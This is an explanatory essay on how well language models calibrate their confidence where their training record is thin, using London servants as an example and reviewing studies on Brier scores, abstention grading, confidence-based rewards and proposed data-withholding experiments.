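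London's housemaids can no longer be interviewed. A model could still point to the Old Bailey proceedings, as long as it added that the court had little reason to ask maids what they thought of the families they worked for.

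## Lowering confidence where the record is thin

If a model refers readers to the Old Bailey proceedings, they learn where to look for the servants' side, but not how far to trust the answer the model has already given. To judge that, they need the model to state lower confidence on subjects its training corpus barely covers. A good overall calibration score doesn't show that the model does this.

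### Calibration by group

Suppose someone asks a model 100 questions about households in eighteenth-century London. Eighty are about employers, whom the corpus covers well, and the model gets 76 of them right. Twenty are about servants, and it gets 8 right. If the model gives every answer with 84% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated overall, because it gets 84 of the 100 questions right. But it is right on 95% of the questions about employers and only 40% of those about servants, so its confidence is 11 points too low for employers and 44 points too high for servants. These errors cancel in the overall average because there are four times as many questions about employers.

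Calibration by group means that confidence matches accuracy within each group. Researchers often measure the mismatch as expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. In the example, this error is 0 for all 100 questions together, 0.11 for employers and 0.44 for servants.

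The Brier score measures each answer separately, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. If *q* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the average of (*q* − *a*)². A lower score is better. At 84% confidence, a right answer adds 0.16² = 0.0256 and a wrong one adds 0.84² = 0.7056.

| Stated confidence | Employers | Servants | All questions |
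|---|---|---|---|
| 84% for every answer | 0.060 | 0.434 | 0.134 |
| 95% for employers, 40% for servants | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.086 |

The answers are the same in both rows, so the whole improvement comes from matching confidence to the group. The improvement would be easy to miss in a test with fewer questions about servants. If only 2% of the questions were about servants, and accuracy in each group stayed the same, the overall difference would shrink from 0.048 to about 0.006.

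Real models show similar patterns. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. *Zuse* (2026) reports a low overall calibration error on a suite of tests in European languages, but the error for individual sources ranged from 0.007 to 0.091 and was highest on a Norwegian quiz.

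A researcher still has to choose the groups. If they sorted the London questions by parish, and each parish had the same mix of employers and servants, every parish would look well calibrated.

### Why training and grading encourage guesses

Kalai and colleagues proved a minimum rate at which models write false statements, which helps explain why models make confident errors about thinly documented facts. Their proof uses the fact that any model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the classifier often confuses true statements with false ones, the model must write false ones at roughly twice the classifier's error rate or more.

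No classifier can pick out an arbitrary fact that it has never met. A birthday missing from the corpus looks just like the 364 wrong dates. The proof estimates how often such facts come up from the share that appear exactly once, which is the Good–Turing method. With probability of at least 99%, the result is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share that state a fact found nowhere else in the corpus, and *m* is the number of possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. With 100 million examples, an *s* of 0.2 and 364 wrong dates, the minimum is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% when δ is near zero.

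The theorem applies to questions drawn from the same distribution as the corpus. A servant's birthday raises *s* if a clerk recorded it once, but has no effect on *s* if nobody did. The bound therefore covers facts that are rare in the record but not facts that are missing from it.

Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A system could avoid them by answering from a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know". But nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong grading, which rewards guessing.

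"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". Answering then gains points on average only when the model's probability of being right is above *t*. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses three points. In the London example, a model that answers everything scores 84 − 16 × 3 = 36, while one that declines every question about servants scores 76 − 4 × 3 = 64. Under right-or-wrong grading, the first model would score higher, 84 to 76.

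The second model is more reliable, but it withholds eight right answers about servants. Giving those answers with 40% confidence would be more useful to a historian, who could then check them.

Stating the threshold may not be enough to make a model follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which the way researchers offered abstention often affected behaviour more than the penalty for wrong answers did. In one, telling models to abstain changed their behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. In another, leading models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, but still didn't choose the answers that would have earned the most points.

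### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also build the penalty into training. A common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. As *TIAR* (2026) explains, a model with probability *p* of being right then gets an average reward of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 for answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above 50%. That threshold is the same for every subject, and a model with 40% accuracy on the questions about servants would decline them all.

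A heavier penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to decline everything. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model solved about 70% of the school mathematics problems it answered, so a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34, made answering and declining equally rewarding. At four times that penalty, the model declined at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question and reinforce the better ones. If every answer is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

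Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence instead of choosing whether to answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error from the Brier score. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model gives it confidence *q*, the average reward works out to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, *p*², is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

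Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. Answering properly required two of those paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both from two thirds of the examples, so the model practised lowering its confidence when evidence was missing. The table gives the model's expected calibration error.

| Training | Practised task | Average of six other tasks |
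|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on the practised task was about the same with either reward, at 62% to 63%. The method clearly helped on the other tasks too, but their average gap of 21 points is still large. The six tasks also covered trivia, science and mathematics, which have plenty written about them. The paragraphs were missing from a prompt that the model could read in full, but a model cannot reread its training corpus to see what was left out.

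### How current models compare

Leading models were poor at declining questions they couldn't properly answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that nobody could properly answer as asked. Models did fairly well when the answer was unknown to everyone, but struggled when a question rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Larger models did barely better, and two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway.

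*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions. Its net score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and leaves abstentions neutral. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and only three models were above zero. Scores have risen a great deal since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removes questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and gets 79% of questions right.

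Those two figures suggest that Fable 5.2 still guesses. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly answers only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. Artificial Analysis breaks the results down by subject and programming language, but not by region or historical period, so the results could hide the same difference as in the London example.

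Studies that do compare languages find large differences. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured how much worse models' calibration was in other languages than in English. The gap was 18.5 points for Llama 3 (trained mainly on English), 5.5 for Qwen2.5 (trained on 29 languages), and 1.6 for Qwen3 (trained on 119). Training on more languages probably helped, although Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text as Qwen2.5.

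In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) separated the effect of a question's language from that of its subject. Before answering, two models estimated their chance of being right on English trivia, on the same trivia in Marathi, and on 201 questions that native speakers wrote from local Marathi news. The figures are expected calibration errors.

| Model | English trivia | Translated into Marathi | Local Marathi facts |
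|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |

Translation made little difference to GPT-5.4's error, while local subjects roughly doubled it. When the models estimated their confidence after answering, the errors on local facts fell to 0.287 and 0.255, which is still high. This is consistent with confidence not falling enough where the corpus is thin. But Kale cautions that the question sets differ in other ways. One of the local questions asks which city the party leader Bachchu Kadu was visiting in 2023, and a model might do just as badly on an equally minor question about a politician in Ohio.

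Correcting a model's average confidence for a language is fairly easy, but it doesn't show which answers to trust. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The models gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 82% of the time in English but only 60% in the African languages, compared with 50% by chance. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. If its confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly, it could have answered 51%.

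Grimbly then recalibrated each model for each language. The calibration error in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. But the share of questions a model could safely answer stayed at 7.5%, because recalibration lowers confidence without changing how the answers rank by confidence. In the same way, a model that gives every answer about servants with 40% confidence is calibrated for that group, but a historian still can't tell which eight answers are right.

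The cause of the difference is less certain. Confidence also ranked answers poorly on the hardest English questions, so the models may just find the African-language questions harder. When Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. But the models still got fewer of those questions right in the African languages, so the comparison could not establish the cause.

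### Teaching a model about its sources

A historian who doubts an account can usually explain why, for example because it relies on a single witness who disliked the person described. A model could give reasons like these if it learned where its information came from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes one way to teach a model this. The researchers give every document in the pretraining corpus a unique identifier, then fine-tune the model on examples that answer a question and name the document behind the answer. They test it on documents that were in the pretraining corpus but not in those examples, to check whether it can attribute knowledge beyond the examples.

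*It's All Training* (2026) builds a corpus almost entirely from 58,698 chosen Wikipedia articles. Some of its training examples include retrieved passages and answers that cite them. About 20% of the main question-and-answer examples call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to always give one. The researchers credit part of their models' factual precision to the models declining to invent details about unfamiliar subjects.

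A model that can name its sources can't necessarily estimate the probability that an event was recorded. It could report that its account of a household rests on forty letters from employers and none from servants. That would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show how many of the servants' complaints went unrecorded.

Overlapping sources could sometimes be used to estimate how often one of them records a type of event. Suppose household account books list 200 dismissals of servants, and the employers' letters from the same houses mention 10 of them. The letters then have a recording probability of about 5% for dismissals. A model trained on labelled sources might learn many such rates and apply them to houses whose account books are lost. But this works only for events that some other source recorded, and account books don't record things like what maids thought of their employers.

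Models may already have some of the information such an estimate needs. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, studied the Pythia models, whose entire training corpus is searchable. The real names in their test typically appeared in the corpus hundreds of times, and the invented ones at most once or twice. A simple classifier could tell the two apart using the models' internal states, and it worked well in all models with more than 2 billion parameters.

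Writers are more likely to mention a major event in the life of someone they discuss often, so how often a name appears is a rough guide to recording probability. It can mislead when writers discussed someone constantly but only from their own point of view, as employers did with their servants.

The Pythia models rarely used this signal. When asked where an unfamiliar cyclist was born, they tended to name a particular place, though a vaguer answer such as "Australia" would have been safer. Srinivas and colleagues suggest training models to give less specific answers about unfamiliar names. This would suit historical questions, because a model might have good evidence that a maid came from the countryside but no evidence of which village.

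### The missing answer key

A more basic problem with confidence training is that someone needs to know the right answers. Those answers usually come from the same record as the corpus. Even the 20 questions about servants in the London example could be used in a test only because someone had written down the answers.

Suppose people might ask 100 questions about servants, and surviving records contain answers to only 20. A model gets 8 of those 20 right and learns to give such answers with 40% confidence. If it would get only 8 of the other 80 right, its accuracy across all 100 is 16%, and its confidence is two and a half times that. Testing would not reveal the error, because there are no recorded answers to check the other 80 against. The model's confidence could also be too low, because some facts were so ordinary that nobody recorded them, and a model would easily guess those.

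*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) lists six recent methods for training models to abstain and notes that all of them rely on something checkable, such as a verifiable answer or a missing premise. Its experiment instead trains a model to judge whether evidence is sufficient when no formal answer exists. This task is closer to a historian's problem, but someone has to decide what counts as sufficient. If another model trained on the same record decides, it may overlook the same gaps.

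A few tests use questions whose answers come from outside the record. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which they call unknowable, such as what colour a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner was on 1 April 2026. Somebody who had seen the kiosk could answer, even if no corpus contained the answer. Over the whole test, the best two models had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. Random guesses given with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than this. On the unknowable questions, however, the better models were slightly underconfident, tending to give 25% confidence even though they guessed right more often than that.

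This is encouraging, but a question about a kiosk on a certain day is obviously hard to answer from memory. A question about what housemaids did on Sundays looks like ordinary history, so it gives a model fewer signs that its answer may be wrong.

Open problems in mathematics also have answers that no corpus contains. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of resolving each of 100 conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved about 10% of the conjectures. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, and giving every conjecture a 10% chance would have scored about 0.09. Its estimates still tended to be higher for the conjectures it resolved. The study measures whether a model can predict its own success, which is a different skill from knowing what an archive left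 out. Mathematicians can also check a proof, while nobody can check a lost opinion.

### Withholding documents on purpose

Researchers could create a gap whose contents they know by training two models identically, except that one corpus lacks a chosen body of documents, such as the Old Bailey proceedings. They would also need to remove copies and close paraphrases from that corpus, and add unrelated text to keep both corpora the same size. Both models would then get the same post-training, with no questions about the withheld documents.

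The researchers would next ask both models two sets of questions. One set would depend on the withheld documents, and the other, of similar difficulty, on documents that both models had learned from. Suppose the complete model gets 70% of each set right and is well calibrated. The other model should still get about 70% of the second set right, but perhaps only 30% of the first. Its confidence could follow any of these patterns:

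| Model trained without the documents | Confidence on withheld subjects | Confidence on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Its doubt matches the gap | 30% | 70% |
| It doesn't register the gap | 70% | 70% |
| It has become cautious about everything | 30% | 30% |

Only the first pattern would show that a model lowers its confidence where its record is thin. Without the other subjects, the test could not distinguish the first pattern from the third.

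A third model, trained with an equal amount of text removed at random from the same collections, would separate the effect of a systematic omission from the effect of having less text. Removing every servant's testimony leaves only other people's accounts of servants, while random removal leaves some of each. If models lost confidence after random removal but not after the removal of servants' testimony, the remaining accounts would probably be keeping them from recognizing the gap.

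Researchers could also give the same models open requests, such as one for a general account of domestic service. They could see whether the deprived model mentioned that servants' testimony was scarce, and whether it could estimate how much was missing. They could check its response against the known gap, which is never possible with a real archive.

Of the several studies that have run parts of this test, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) comes closest in design. The researchers removed every document relevant to a set of trivia questions from the C4 corpus and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus, but changed little on those with few, because the original model had also done badly on them. A test of doubt should therefore withhold documents that a model trained on the full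 corpus has learned well. The study compared the two models' accuracy but not their confidence.

Newer experiments have also compared models trained with and without certain text. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* did this for the programming language Rust and measured how well the models predicted and wrote code. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical text and measured surprisal and how well the models answered questions. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compared models whose training differed in a single example and tracked how that example affected their text prediction.

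Liu's work with small models of Classical Chinese comes closest to measuring doubt, since the models' surprisal rose in exactly the decades whose court records were missing. But Chen and colleagues found, using invented events, that surprisal can rise without any change in what a model writes. No published study appears to have combined matched models, stated confidence and a comparison set of questions, as a full test would require.

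The corpus from *It's All Training* would be a convenient place to start. It draws on every section of its 10,000 most important articles, but only on the opening summaries of about 40,000 others. Researchers could ask a model trained on it about facts in the unused sections, and train a second model with those sections included. However, another model wrote the training examples from those articles, and it may have added some of the unused facts from its own knowledge.
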